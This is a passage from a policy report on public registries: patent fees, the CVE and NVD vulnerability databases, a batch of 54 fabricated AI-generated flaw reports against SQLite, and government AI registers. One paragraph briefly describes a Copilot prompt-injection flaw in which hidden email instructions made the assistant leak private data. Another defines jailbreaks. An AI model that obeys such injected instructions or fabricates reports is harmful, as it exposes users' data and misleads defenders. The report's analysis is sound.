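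Frakes and Wasserman (2013), in *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?*, investigated whether this changed the office's decisions. They compared applications that were worth different amounts to the office in fees, because the applications also changed after 1991 and comparing grant rates before and after would have proved little. For example, owners paid the first renewal fee on about 94 percent of semiconductor patents but only 62 percent of amusement device patents.

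After 1991, grant rates in the quarter of technologies with the highest renewal rates rose by about 6.8 percentage points relative to the lowest quarter. Grant rates for large companies rose by 6.4 points relative to small applicants, so the half-price fees that Congress had introduced to help small inventors seem to have hurt them. Neither gap had been widening before the reform, and both were larger when the office was short of money. Frakes and Wasserman conclude that its managers were trying to keep the office running, not to enlarge its budget in general. These figures are differences between groups, so they cannot be used to work out how many patents the office should have refused.

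Congress also spent some of the fees on other things, a practice known as fee diversion. It began in 1992 and seems to have peaked around the turn of the century. For 2002 the office expected to collect about $1.35 billion, and Congress withheld $304 million of that year's fees while releasing a similar sum from earlier years. Diversion had the unexpected benefit that the office favoured high-fee applicants less in those years, because extra grants no longer brought it as much extra money.

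From 2004, Congress let the patent office spend as much as it expected to collect in fees, but not anything it collected beyond that. The America Invents Act of 2011 let the office set its own fees and created a reserve fund for surplus fees that only it may use. Congress must still approve the spending, so the fund makes it harder, but not impossible, to divert the fees to other uses.

The imbalance in the fees also remains. Under the schedule that took effect in January 2025, an applicant without a discount pays $2,000 at the start. If the office grants the patent and the owner renews it for its full term, the office collects another $15,760. Wasserman found no official figure for the average cost of an examination after 2017, when it was about $4,300. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Commerce Department, which oversees the patent office, was considering a charge of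 1 to 5 percent of each patent's value to raise money for the government. The reserve fund would offer little protection if the government wanted patents to produce general revenue.

In her Senate testimony, Wasserman proposed setting examination fees at the full cost of examination, abolishing the fee for issuing a patent and separating renewal income from the office's budget. Higher upfront fees would deter some poorer inventors, unless Congress paid for their discounts. The corresponding rule for an AI register would be to charge every filer on the same basis, whatever the office decides.

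### What the government keeps out

US law also keeps some inventions out of the public patent record. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if defence officials judge that publishing it would harm national security. The inventor can claim compensation, and the order lapses after a year unless officials renew it. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

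Secrecy seems to slow the spread of knowledge. Furman and colleagues cite a 2019 study of the Second World War, when the patent office kept thousands of applications secret. The longer a patent had been kept secret, the less often later inventors cited it, and terms from the secret chemical patents were less likely to appear in product catalogues. An AI register would surely need a similar exception for secrecy, at least for military systems. It could borrow two safeguards from the patent rules, a yearly renewal of each exception and a published count of exceptions, so that outsiders know how many entries are withheld.

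### Why inventors file

The US patent office receives more than half a million voluntary applications a year. Inventors apply because they want the right to exclude competitors. That right also helps keep patents informative, because a patent that does not explain the invention well enough is invalid, and a competitor accused of infringement has a strong reason to prove it. Inventors who prefer secrecy can choose not to apply, which does little damage because nobody expects a patent office to list every invention.

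Unlike a patent holder, an AI developer that files an entry in a register gains no exclusive right. The entry gives information to competitors, journalists and claimants' lawyers, so the developer is safer if it is vague. No rival would go to court to show that the entry disclosed too little. The results from the patent libraries are good evidence that exact, accessible disclosures can be useful, but they are no reason to expect AI companies to write such disclosures.

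The law would have to supply the missing motives. McKernon and colleagues' rule that businesses may use only registered models would give developers a reason to file. Someone would also need a reason to challenge poor entries, as competitors challenge weak patents. A legislature could give tenants like Ana that reason through a rule about missing facts. If the maker of a screening tool left a required fact out of the register, the court would assume the version least favourable to the maker until the maker proved otherwise.

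## What happens when reports outgrow the money and staff? The case of software vulnerability databases

Companies usually have no legal duty to report software vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that attackers can exploit, to the databases that collect them, and they get nothing like a patent in return. They still send in tens of thousands of reports a year, many about defects in their own products. Public offices then have difficulty turning those reports into something a hospital or a bank can use. The main American office fell behind in 2024 and has not caught up.

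### From a flaw to a repair

Suppose a researcher finds that a malicious web page can take over a Windows computer. She tells Microsoft privately so that it can prepare a fix before criminals learn of the flaw. The flaw also needs a name that everyone will use, so the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which began in 1999, gives each flaw an identifier made up of a year and a serial number. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) gives the example of CVE-2024-43573, a Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed in 2024. Security tools, news reports and government warnings can all use that number to refer to the same flaw. The US inventories of government AI lack such shared identifiers.

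Hundreds of organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, may assign these numbers. They include national cybersecurity teams and many software companies, which number the flaws in their own products. Microsoft is one, so it would assign the number in this example. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the programme, handles flaws that no other authority covers and takes reports through a public web form. Whoever assigns the number also writes a short public record that describes the flaw.

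Within about an hour, an automated process copies the record into the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In a step called enrichment, analysts there add a severity score out of 10, a code for the type of mistake, links to further information and a machine-readable statement of exactly which products and versions have the flaw. A hospital's scanning software can then compare that statement with the programs on the hospital's computers and list the machines that need an update.

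The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), another US agency, keeps a separate catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using. Federal civilian agencies must fix these within two weeks. This is the only point in the chain where an entry triggers a legal duty. The duty falls on the software's users, and the company that made the mistake does not have to explain it to anyone.

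| Step | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Researchers, vendors and, increasingly, AI companies | Employers, or vendors that offer rewards |
| Numbering it and writing the record | About 470 organisations | Mostly those organisations; the US government for MITRE's and CISA's records |
| Running the central list | MITRE | CISA, under a contract |
| Enrichment | Contractors at NIST, and a separate CISA team | NIST and CISA |
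| Repair | Vendors write the update and users install it | Each pays its own costs |

Volunteers therefore produce most of the records. In the six months to September 2025 the CVE programme published nearly 23,500 records, and US taxpayers paid for about 2,264 of them, or 9.6 percent, according to The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo as CISA, board members debate*. The rest still depend on a central list with a single funder.

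### One paymaster

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE board, the agency and industry representatives who oversee the programme, that its contract would expire the next day. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the existing list would stay online but nobody would add new flaws to it. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that CISA, which was facing deep budget cuts, extended the contract that night. According to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE's CVE program for 11 months* (2025), CISA used an option in a $57.8 million agreement to keep the programme going for another 11 months, until March 2026.

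Some board members had already prepared an alternative. On 16 April they announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that would take over the programme, because they thought a service used worldwide should not depend on a single government. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* noted that Luxembourg's computer emergency centre launched a decentralised numbering scheme at about the same time. In May 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened a European Vulnerability Database. A 2022 EU law had already ordered it, but the scare gave European governments a stronger reason to want one. The European database draws heavily on CVE records, though, so it could not easily replace them.

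CISA rejected handing the programme over. In September 2025 it published a plan to lead the programme itself and argued that private owners would face conflicts of interest, since software companies can lose money and reputation when they disclose flaws. Several board members, speaking anonymously to The Record, replied that CISA was one of 470 contributors and had never set the programme's strategy. They had also asked to see the terms of the MITRE contract and received no answer.

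The money is now safer. CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract so that it no longer has an expiry date hanging over it, and the programme seems to have a protected line in CISA's budget, Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reported from unnamed sources. The board still cannot read the contract. One person close to the programme called it "a mystery contract with a mystery number", in a copy of the article on longform.social. The people who oversee the programme therefore do not know what MITRE has to deliver or on what terms CISA could stop paying. (Other ways of funding such services come up later, with the question of who should run AI records.)

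### The arithmetic of a fixed staff

The NVD had a worse contract problem, because its contract did lapse. *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), by the Office of Inspector General at NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, reports that NIST used one contractor for nearly all enrichment, under a rule that the work must go to a small business. In January 2021 a larger company bought the contractor. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement, but they had none when the contract ended in February 2024, and enrichment almost stopped. A new contract began in May, but the new analysts did not finish their training until November.

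CISA also stopped funding the NVD in the 2024 budget year, after providing nearly $3.8 million, about half of the database's funding, in 2023. NIST's lawyers objected that the inspector general had made the shortfall look like the result of managers' reluctance to ask for money, when NIST's laboratories had lost about $20 million in the same year. NIST found one-off sums of about $2.3 million for 2024 and $2 million for 2025, each little more than half of what CISA had provided in 2023.

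In May 2024 NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The backlog was about 13,000 flaws at the start of June, so the analysts had to enrich about 3,250 old flaws a month as well as the new ones. The inspector general put the total at 6,200 a month. The team has never managed more than 5,000, and would have reached only about 5,300 if every analyst had been fully trained and had done nothing else. NIST could have calculated before it made the promise that its analysts could not meet the deadline. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

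NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026). But companies and researchers reported 48,171 that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), so the backlog still grew. NIST says that submissions rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. They then rose much faster, partly because AI tools had become good at finding flaws. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the CVE programme had published more than 67,000 CVEs in 2026 by 18 September, and that the total passed 100,000 by 18 November.

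The table shows what would have happened if NIST had gone on trying to enrich everything at its 2025 speed.

| Period | New CVEs | Enriched | Added to the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48,171 | nearly 42,000 | about 6,000 |
| 1 January to 18 November 2026, at the 2025 speed | over 100,000 | about 37,000 | over 63,000 |

To keep up, NIST would have needed about 2.7 times as many analysts, or analysts who worked 2.7 times as fast. Dropping severity scoring would not have been enough. Severity scores and product statements together take up about 80 percent of enrichment time, and product statements alone take more than half, so scoring takes less than 30 percent. Without scoring, the analysts' output could have risen by about 43 percent at most, to some 60,000 a year.

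Hiring ahead of demand would not have worked either. The inspector general expected the 2026 total to pass 60,000, and Jerry Gamblin, an engineer at Cisco, forecast 70,135. An office with enough staff for the higher forecast would still have been short by almost a third before the end of November. Extra staff hired only to clear a backlog do not solve the problem, because a new backlog starts to form as soon as they leave.

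On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw in its database. It now gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical. Other flaws still appear in the database, labelled as not scheduled for enrichment, and users can email to ask for an exception. NIST also moved the whole backlog from before 1 March 2026 into the unscheduled category, so those flaws no longer count as a backlog even though nobody has enriched them.

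Triage is better than making a dangerous flaw wait behind thousands of trivial ones. However, prioritizing exploited flaws comes too late for the first victims, because CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only after attackers have used it. Under the old system, NIST was slow even with these flaws. The inspector general checked 226 that CISA had added between February 2024 and December 2025 and found that NIST had taken more than one working day to enrich 34 percent of them. The inspector general chose the one-day limit because NIST had not set one.

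The burden has moved to users. A large bank can buy commercial data on the unscheduled flaws, but a small town's IT office probably can't. Just Security warns of a two-tier system in which vendors, insurers and governments lose their common reference. Some of that loss came before the triage. The inspector general surveyed the security professionals who had written to Congress in April 2024 about the backlog, and 75 percent of those who replied said they relied on the NVD less than before. Having complained publicly, they were probably among its unhappiest users, but 80 percent agreed that it offered data they could not get elsewhere.

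Poor coordination made things worse, though it accounts for little of the gap. CISA began its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024, but NIST did not use CISA's data until March 2025 because its system could not show which agency had supplied a fact. The inspector general counted at least 21,000 duplicated tasks, some of them done by the same contractor for both agencies. The duplication cost NIST about $200,000 over 20 months, compared with an NVD budget that had been more than $7 million a year.

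### Vendors that mark their own work

NIST used to give every flaw its own severity score, even if the numbering authority had already supplied one. Since April 2026 it has not done so routinely, but it may still step in if a score clearly conflicts with the public facts or if a user asks.

The score matters because many organisations repair the highest-scoring flaws first. A vendor that scores its own flaw has a reason to score it low, since a critical rating brings bad press and worries customers. But the vendor may also know more about the flaw than an outside analyst, who sees only public information. NIST's officials told the inspector general that vendors' scores might be biased, but offered no evidence, and the inspector general recommended that they spend their scoring time on other enrichment work. The estimated saving was $800,000 over two years.

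The inspector general also argued that scoring is too subjective for a second score to add much. Three of the office's cybersecurity specialists scored a random sample of flaws, with two scoring each flaw separately. Of the 69 flaws they could analyse, the two agreed on every element of the score for only eight, or 12 percent. This was a strict test, because two people can differ on one element and still reach similar scores. It also didn't involve NIST's analysts, who train for months and double-check their scores. The result is a reason to score carefully, but it is weak evidence that NIST's scores were worthless.

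NIST could have settled the question of bias cheaply by scoring a random sample of flaws each month and publishing how far each vendor's scores fell below NIST's. An office that registers AI systems will face the same choice, because developers will supply the test results and risk ratings for their own products. If it can't afford to check every entry, random checks with published results would at least give developers a reason to be careful.

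Vendors also have a say in the rules. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 August list members from Microsoft, Red Hat, Broadcom and other software companies alongside officials from CISA and NIST. The company members bring knowledge that the programme needs, but they also help govern a system that records flaws in their own companies' products.

### Fifty-four invented flaws

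In late July 2026 a new account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, published 55 reports of flaws, most of them in SQLite, a small database engine used in a vast number of phones and programs. The reports looked professional and had CVE numbers. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company JFrog tried to reproduce the flaws. They downloaded the SQLite versions named in the reports, ran the reports' attack code and watched for memory errors.

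Berger set out six cases in detail, and none of the attacks worked. One report placed the flaw at lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines. Another placed it in a function that SQLite's developers did not write until more than two years after the version in question. JFrog judged 54 of the 55 reports to be fabricated and one to describe a real bug with unchecked details. Berger suspected that someone had generated them all with AI. His evidence includes the result of an AI-text detector, and such detectors make mistakes. The evidence that the flaws did not exist is much stronger, because some of the code named in the reports was missing.

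Other people had noticed too. On 28 July Petr Khartskhaev called two of the entries "completely bogus reports" in a reply on a Red Hat bug tracker that Nair (2026) had opened for one of the flaws. MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026). Only some of the entries had reached the public list by then.

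The NVD rated several of the invented flaws critical, with scores as high as 9.8, and CISA's enrichment team agreed. Red Hat initially gave one the maximum score of 10. All three followed procedure by scoring what the reports described, and no step in the process requires anyone to reproduce a flaw. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, pointed out that MITRE and most others that assign numbers to flaws in other people's code work on the "honor system", because they lack the money, the software or the details to check.

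People who knew the code or ran it caught this, and the independent second score that NIST has given up would not have. With AI, anyone can now produce a plausible technical report in seconds, but checking one still took JFrog's researchers real work. Berger warns that companies that let AI agents repair flaws automatically could end up with needless changes to their programs. Operators of an AI register or incident database with a public form should expect invented entries on the first day, and some will come from people who want to harm a competitor.

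### What the agencies did next

On 22 September 2026 CISA published a framework for what it calls the CVE programme's "quality era". It covers governance, participants, technical systems and the content of records, and it suggests measures such as the share of records that need correcting after publication. It sets no targets or deadlines, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*.

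NIST asked the public in August how it should rebuild the NVD, with replies due by 13 October. It is also building an AI tool called V-etalon to help with enrichment, according to NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future*. Automation is the only workable remedy, since no likely budget would pay for 2.7 times the staff, let alone more each year. It would need a safeguard against invented reports, because an AI tool that scores a false description will make the same mistake as a person, and make it faster. Think tanks have suggested simpler steps. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) proposes a formal division of work between NIST and CISA, an online portal where vendors can submit product names (they now send them by email), and a permanent council of users.

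The CVE programme has meanwhile opened a six-month trial to AI companies, whose models can find flaws by the hundred. Under the *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, these companies may assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other people's software. They must supply reproducible evidence, and a person must validate each finding. If the vendor is a numbering authority, they must leave the numbering to it. Otherwise they must tell the vendor first and wait 72 hours. These requirements are stricter than those MITRE sets for members of the public who use its web form. Requiring reproducible evidence from everyone would have stopped the SQLite batch, but it would also have turned away some honest reporters who lack the skill to build a demonstration.

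The largest new scheme is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI tools find. The White House (2026) launched it in July under an executive order of 2 June, and the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with private companies. It is meant to collect reports, remove false and duplicate ones, and get repairs to the operators of banks, power grids and similar systems. Reports arrive through a system run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.

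Cybersecurity Dive reported a month after the launch that security experts were doubtful. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that the Carnegie Mellon group had too few analysts, so reports might wait for weeks or months, as they did at the NVD. She also said that a single store of unfixed flaws would be a tempting target for hackers. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor argued that Congress had already given this job to CISA, which the administration had since cut back, and that private companies were doing the work well. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, thought the government could usefully tell people which flaws to fix first, but he expected most researchers to keep reporting directly to software makers. Chainguard has its own coordination project, so he has an interest in the outcome.

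The objection about theft is the most serious. The gang that attacked the British Library stole staff files and disrupted reading rooms, but a gang that copied Gold Eagle's files would have working ways to break into systems that nobody had yet repaired. By 29 July the government had published no rules on the confidentiality of submissions or on how it would set priorities, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and companies that don't know who will see their reports have good reason to withhold them.

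### Which AI flaws can have a number

AI products are software, so many of their flaws fit the existing CVE scheme. The programme's rules define a vulnerability, roughly, as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A fault that lets an attacker hide commands in a model file, so that they run when someone opens it, qualifies. So do some flaws that exist only because of the way AI models work. In June 2025, for example, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for its office assistant, Copilot. Researchers had shown that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant pass on a user's private data, even if the user never clicked on anything.

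Most complaints about AI fall outside the CVE scheme. Ana, the refused tenant, had a score that counted a dismissed eviction case. That error could not have a CVE number, because nobody attacked anything and the tool worked as its maker had built it. A flaw that let a stranger read her file on the vendor's site by altering the web address could have one. Racial bias, invented facts and dangerous medical advice are excluded for the same reason as Ana's score. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, are a borderline case. The user breaks a rule that the developer set, but often no data leaks and no system stops working.

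Even if the programme widened its definition, its records would describe model behaviour badly. A CVE record names a product and the versions with the flaw, but developers often change a hosted model without giving it a new version number. A conventional flaw is either present or not, while a model may give a dangerous answer to the same question three times in a hundred. One jailbreak may work on models from five companies, so it is unclear who should number it. More training may make a bad answer rarer without removing it, with no clear point at which to mark the record as fixed. The severity score also doesn't measure unfairness.

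The numbering system for AI behaviour remains unsettled. The rules for the AI companies' trial cover flaws that AI finds, and don't explain which behaviours of the models themselves would qualify. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) reports that NIST asked in its consultation whether current identifiers and severity scores are good enough for the age of AI. A 2024 bill in the US House of Representatives, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have told NIST to add AI vulnerabilities to the NVD, but it did not become law.

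Researchers have proposed a parallel system. In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called for a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and better means of passing a report to every developer whose model might share the flaw. Their idea of a flaw includes harmful behaviour that has nothing to do with security. It also differs from an incident, because a tester can report a flaw before it hurts anyone. (What developers must tell governments after something has gone wrong is a separate matter, for a later section.)

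A separate list seems the better choice, with its own identifiers and a cross-reference wherever a flaw also has a CVE number. Adding model behaviour to the NVD would put the hardest reports to verify into a queue that NIST has already stopped trying to clear. The new list could also start with a rule that the CVE programme lacks, requiring each report to include the prompts, the date, the model's name and the number of failures in a stated number of attempts. Staff would rerun a sample before publishing anything. An applicant like Ana could not write such a report, but a tenants' group with access to the tool could submit a hundred test applications with dismissed cases and count the refusals. The office would still need money to rerun the tests, and the vendor would have to let the group in.

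## What do registers of AI used by governments show?

Even a government that struggles to get information from private companies can publish a list of the AI it uses itself. People cannot choose a different tax office or border agency, so they have a strong claim to know what software these offices run. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first such registers in 2020, and several national governments have followed. None of these registers would list the tool that scored Ana, because a private letting agent used it. She might have found an entry if a city housing office had used it.

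### Six registers and their rules

Amsterdam's systems now also appear in the Dutch national Algorithm Register, which opened in 2022 after a motion in parliament. Registration is voluntary, as it was for the two city registers. In September 2025 the government decided that a legal duty to register was not yet appropriate, according to a letter from the responsible minister to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). The register held 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 in July 2025, according to its *Dashboard* (2026).

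Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), public bodies fill in a template for each tool, and a website collects the results. The scheme was voluntary at first and had about six records after more than two years. Ministers made it mandatory for central government in February 2024, and officials added 53 records in the year to May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Tesseract Academy has since counted 136 records from 73 bodies (*Algorithmic transparency corpus*).

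The duty covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), officials imagine a freedom-of-information request for the complete record and leave out only what they could lawfully refuse to release.

The US federal inventory has the firmest legal basis, since Acts of 2020 and 2022 require agencies to list their uses of AI. The latest edition, published on 14 April 2026, contains 3,611 uses, 1,818 of them deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies certify that they use everyday commercial AI products instead of listing each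 use, but they must still list any "high-impact" use individually.

Canada's register is the newest. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which manages the federal public service, built this trial version from existing government documents, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. The Government of Canada (2025) acknowledges that some entries are therefore incomplete.

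| Register | Legal basis | What an entry contains | Latest number | What stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Helsinki | None; the cities chose to publish | Data, processing, discrimination, human oversight, risks | Amsterdam: 69, in the Dutch register | Whatever departments do not volunteer |
| Netherlands | None; ministers have made promises to parliament | Purpose, risk category, impact assessment, status, data | 1,450 (June 2026) | Whatever public bodies do not file |
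| UK | Government policy, not statute | How and why the body uses the tool, its data, its stage of development | 136 (by August 2026) | Tools with no effect on the public; anything exempt under freedom-of-information law |
| United States | Acts of 2020 and 2022, presidential orders | Purpose, stage of development, whether high-impact, safeguards | 3,611 (inventory for 2025) | Defence and intelligence; details of everyday commercial software |
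| Canada | A commitment in the government's AI strategy | Purpose, users, developer, status, data, expected results | 409 (November 2025) | AI inside low-risk commercial products |

None of these rules sets a penalty for a public body that fails to file. The totals are also a poor guide to which government uses the most AI. The British rules would exclude a chatbot that only civil servants use, while most of Canada's entries are for tools used only by civil servants. Even growth within one country is hard to measure. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that US uses rose 105 percent from 1,757 in 2024. But PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives 2,133 for 2024, which would make the increase 69 percent. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the growth probably reflects both better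 reporting and new uses, along with a large jump at NASA.

Other governments differ in what they require public bodies to report and how much they publish. In February 2024, Quebec's minister for digital affairs ordered public bodies to report their uses of AI, according to the Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Affairs. Ontario requires similar reports but keeps most of them internal. Australia requires each agency to publish a statement about its use of AI instead of filing entries in a shared register. A year after this duty began, many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to the Australian research centre ADM+S (*Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). Some public bodies in the EU must also register high-risk systems in a separate European database, which the next section covers.

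### What a traveller could learn from one entry

Suppose a Canada Border Services Agency officer takes a traveller aside for questioning, and the traveller suspects that software picked her out. The Canadian register has an entry for Fuzzy Search/SSAName3, which the agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) describes what the entry contains.

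| Field | What the agency recorded | What the traveller learns | What she cannot learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Fuzzy Search/SSAName3 | A name to use in a complaint or a request for records | Whether this system flagged her |
| Organisation | Canada Border Services Agency | Which agency to write to | Who within the agency answers for the system |
| Description | Records are "indexed, identified, scored, and ranked" | That the software ranks possible matches | What raises a score, and how high is too high |
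| Developer | An outside vendor | That a private company has a part in it | How Canada controls what the company does with her data |
| Personal information banks | 28 | Which government collections of personal data the system uses | Which record produced the match |

The last field is the most useful to her. A personal information bank is an official description of a set of personal records, which people can use to ask what the government holds about them. The entry lists 28 of these banks, the most for any system in the register. The name "fuzzy search" suggests that the software probably finds names that are similar but not identical, so the traveller may have been confused with someone else. She could check each bank for such a mistake, but it would take a long time.

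She could not find out how the officer used the result. Das and colleagues point out that the entry leaves unclear whether a flag is advice, an automatic trigger for a search or an informal hint. She needs to know this to decide whether to blame the software, the rule or the officer. The entry also gives no error rate and no way to appeal.

A Dutch entry from April 2026 covers a system by the company Actonomy that matches candidates to jobs. The list published by the Algorithm Register shows the system as in use and high-risk, but the field for an impact assessment is empty. The description promises "objective, explainable and legally compliant recommendations", which reads like marketing from the vendor. It would tell a rejected candidate little beyond the employer's favourable view of the software. That field was empty in seven of the ten most recently changed entries on the page, although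 ten entries are too few to represent the whole register.

US agencies also leave blanks in their entries. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent count of the American data, found 445 high-impact uses, for which agencies must test the system, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. For each safeguard, about seven in ten agencies gave no answer. An agency that left the appeal question blank may still have an appeal process, but people can't learn about it from the inventory.

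### The study of Canada's 409 systems

Das and colleagues wanted to know which parts of government decision-making the Canadian entries leave out. They used a framework called ADMAPS (Algorithmic Decision-Making Adapted for the Public Sector), which treats a public decision as the joint product of an algorithm, a bureaucracy and a human being. For the algorithm, the framework covers the data, the kind of help the algorithm gives and the uncertainty in its results. For the bureaucracy, it covers resources, training and law, and for the human being, it covers expertise, values and rules of thumb.

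The researchers took all 409 entries in English, marked empty categories as "unspecified" and counted systems by department, developer, status and use of personal data. One of them read the descriptions and labelled recurring ideas within the framework's categories, and the other three discussed and revised the labels. They also treated missing information as a finding, for example when the description of a system that classifies people did not mention possible errors.

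Government employees were the intended users of 86 percent of the systems. About 43 percent of all systems were developed in-house and 38 percent came from outside vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. At least a fifth used personal information, but nearly a quarter of the entries did not specify what data the system used. About 44 percent of the systems were still in development, and listing them helps anyone who wants to object before a system takes effect.

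The entries were much weaker on the people who work with the systems, and rarely explained how staff learn to interpret a result or recognise a failure. Entries for pilot projects often included statements of uncertainty, while others were worded confidently even for tasks in which errors are normal, such as checking identity documents with computer vision. Many mentioned no limits or risks. If such a tool fails, the officer using it has to notice and deal with the mistake, but the register doesn't list this as part of the job.

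Das and colleagues call the register an instrument of "ontological design", meaning that its categories help determine what people treat as real and open to question. For example, a journalist can use a vendor column to ask why Microsoft has so many contracts, but if there is no column for human discretion, she has no starting point for asking how often officers overrule the software. They warn that registers may become a "performative compliance exercise" in which the public can see AI but cannot contest it.

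Das and colleagues analysed descriptions of the systems, not the systems in use, and they did not measure how often two people working separately would have chosen the same labels. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the government also chose the fields partly based on the data it already had, so an entry may omit training because nobody had asked the department about it. The gaps should therefore not be read as concealment, but the study's main argument still holds, because a missing field limits what outsiders can ask even if nobody intended it to. The Amsterdam and Helsinki entries had a field for human oversight from the start, which shows that the gap is avoidable.

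### How to improve the Canadian register

Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, offered more practical advice during the public consultation on the register. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, she identifies two audiences, officials who want to avoid building the same thing twice and outsiders such as researchers, lawyers and journalists. The first version suits neither especially well, and the public least of all, because it is a data file with 23 columns, many of which repeat the same information in English and French. She recommends a searchable site with a standard page for each system, as in the UK, and a dashboard like the Dutch one. Scott Hazlitt, a private citizen in Manitoba, has since built a site for browsing the official data.

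Scassa would also link each entry to the system's impact assessment, or at least record whether one exists. Federal rules require an assessment for automated decision systems, but Das and colleagues cite a count of 303 tools, of which only 4 percent had a public assessment. Scassa also suggests recording whether and at what point a person oversees the decision, which data points the system uses, and whether it has reduced backlogs or generated complaints. Most of these additions would have helped the traveller.

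Generative AI makes it hard to decide what needs an entry in a register. An official who once pastes an email into a translation tool hardly needs to register that use. But if a tribunal regularly uses AI to summarise evidence, people whose cases depend on those summaries should know. Scassa proposes distinguishing occasional from systematic use, and also considers testing whether the use affects the public. The second test is harder to apply because an internal summary can end up shaping a policy. AI agents will make this harder still, since one agent may do many jobs that a department would once have listed as separate systems.

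She accepts secrecy for defences against cyberattacks and for national security. She would be stricter with the police, because the public ought to be able to debate the questions that facial recognition and predictive policing raise. She also wants rules on how often departments must update their entries, and forms that define each term so that departments do not use the same word for different things.

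The consultation ran from January to March 2026. In June the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat promised to report on the responses in the autumn, but no report seems to have appeared by early December. The responses may still influence the second version of the register, which the Secretariat has promised by the end of the year and was drafting on schedule in June. Until the report or the new version comes out, outsiders cannot tell which suggestions the government has accepted.

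### Systems outside the registers

The strongest evidence that voluntary registers are incomplete comes from the Netherlands, because the dashboard shows which bodies have filed. In June 2026, 147 of the 342 municipalities had published nothing: 58 had not joined the register, and 89 had joined but filed no entries. A village may have nothing to list, but this is unlikely for cities such as Maastricht and Zwolle, which were among the 147. Only two of the 25 regional public health services had published anything.

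The Dutch tax office is a clearer case because it knew what it had left out. In 2025 it had identified 84 "impactful" algorithms and published 35 entries covering 39 of them, which left 45 to finish, according to a finance ministry letter in the papers of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The letter set a 2026 deadline for the benefits agency. That agency's algorithms were among the ones the public had most reason to ask about, because its officials had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud in the childcare benefits scandal.

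Software that public bodies buy is easy to overlook. In October, *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), from Gemeente.nu, a Dutch news site for municipalities, called purchased algorithms a blind spot and described register entries as incomplete. This is probably because staff think of a purchased program as a product, not an algorithm, and because the vendor knows most of the facts that the form asks for.

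Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, but only 42 appear in its register. Das and colleagues found no entry for Chinook, a tool immigration officers use to process applications for visitor visas and for study and work permits. Lawyers and researchers have criticised it for years. The immigration department has described Chinook as a spreadsheet tool without AI, which may explain the omission, or the tool could be listed under another name. Either way, a student refused a permit who searched the register for "Chinook" would find nothing.

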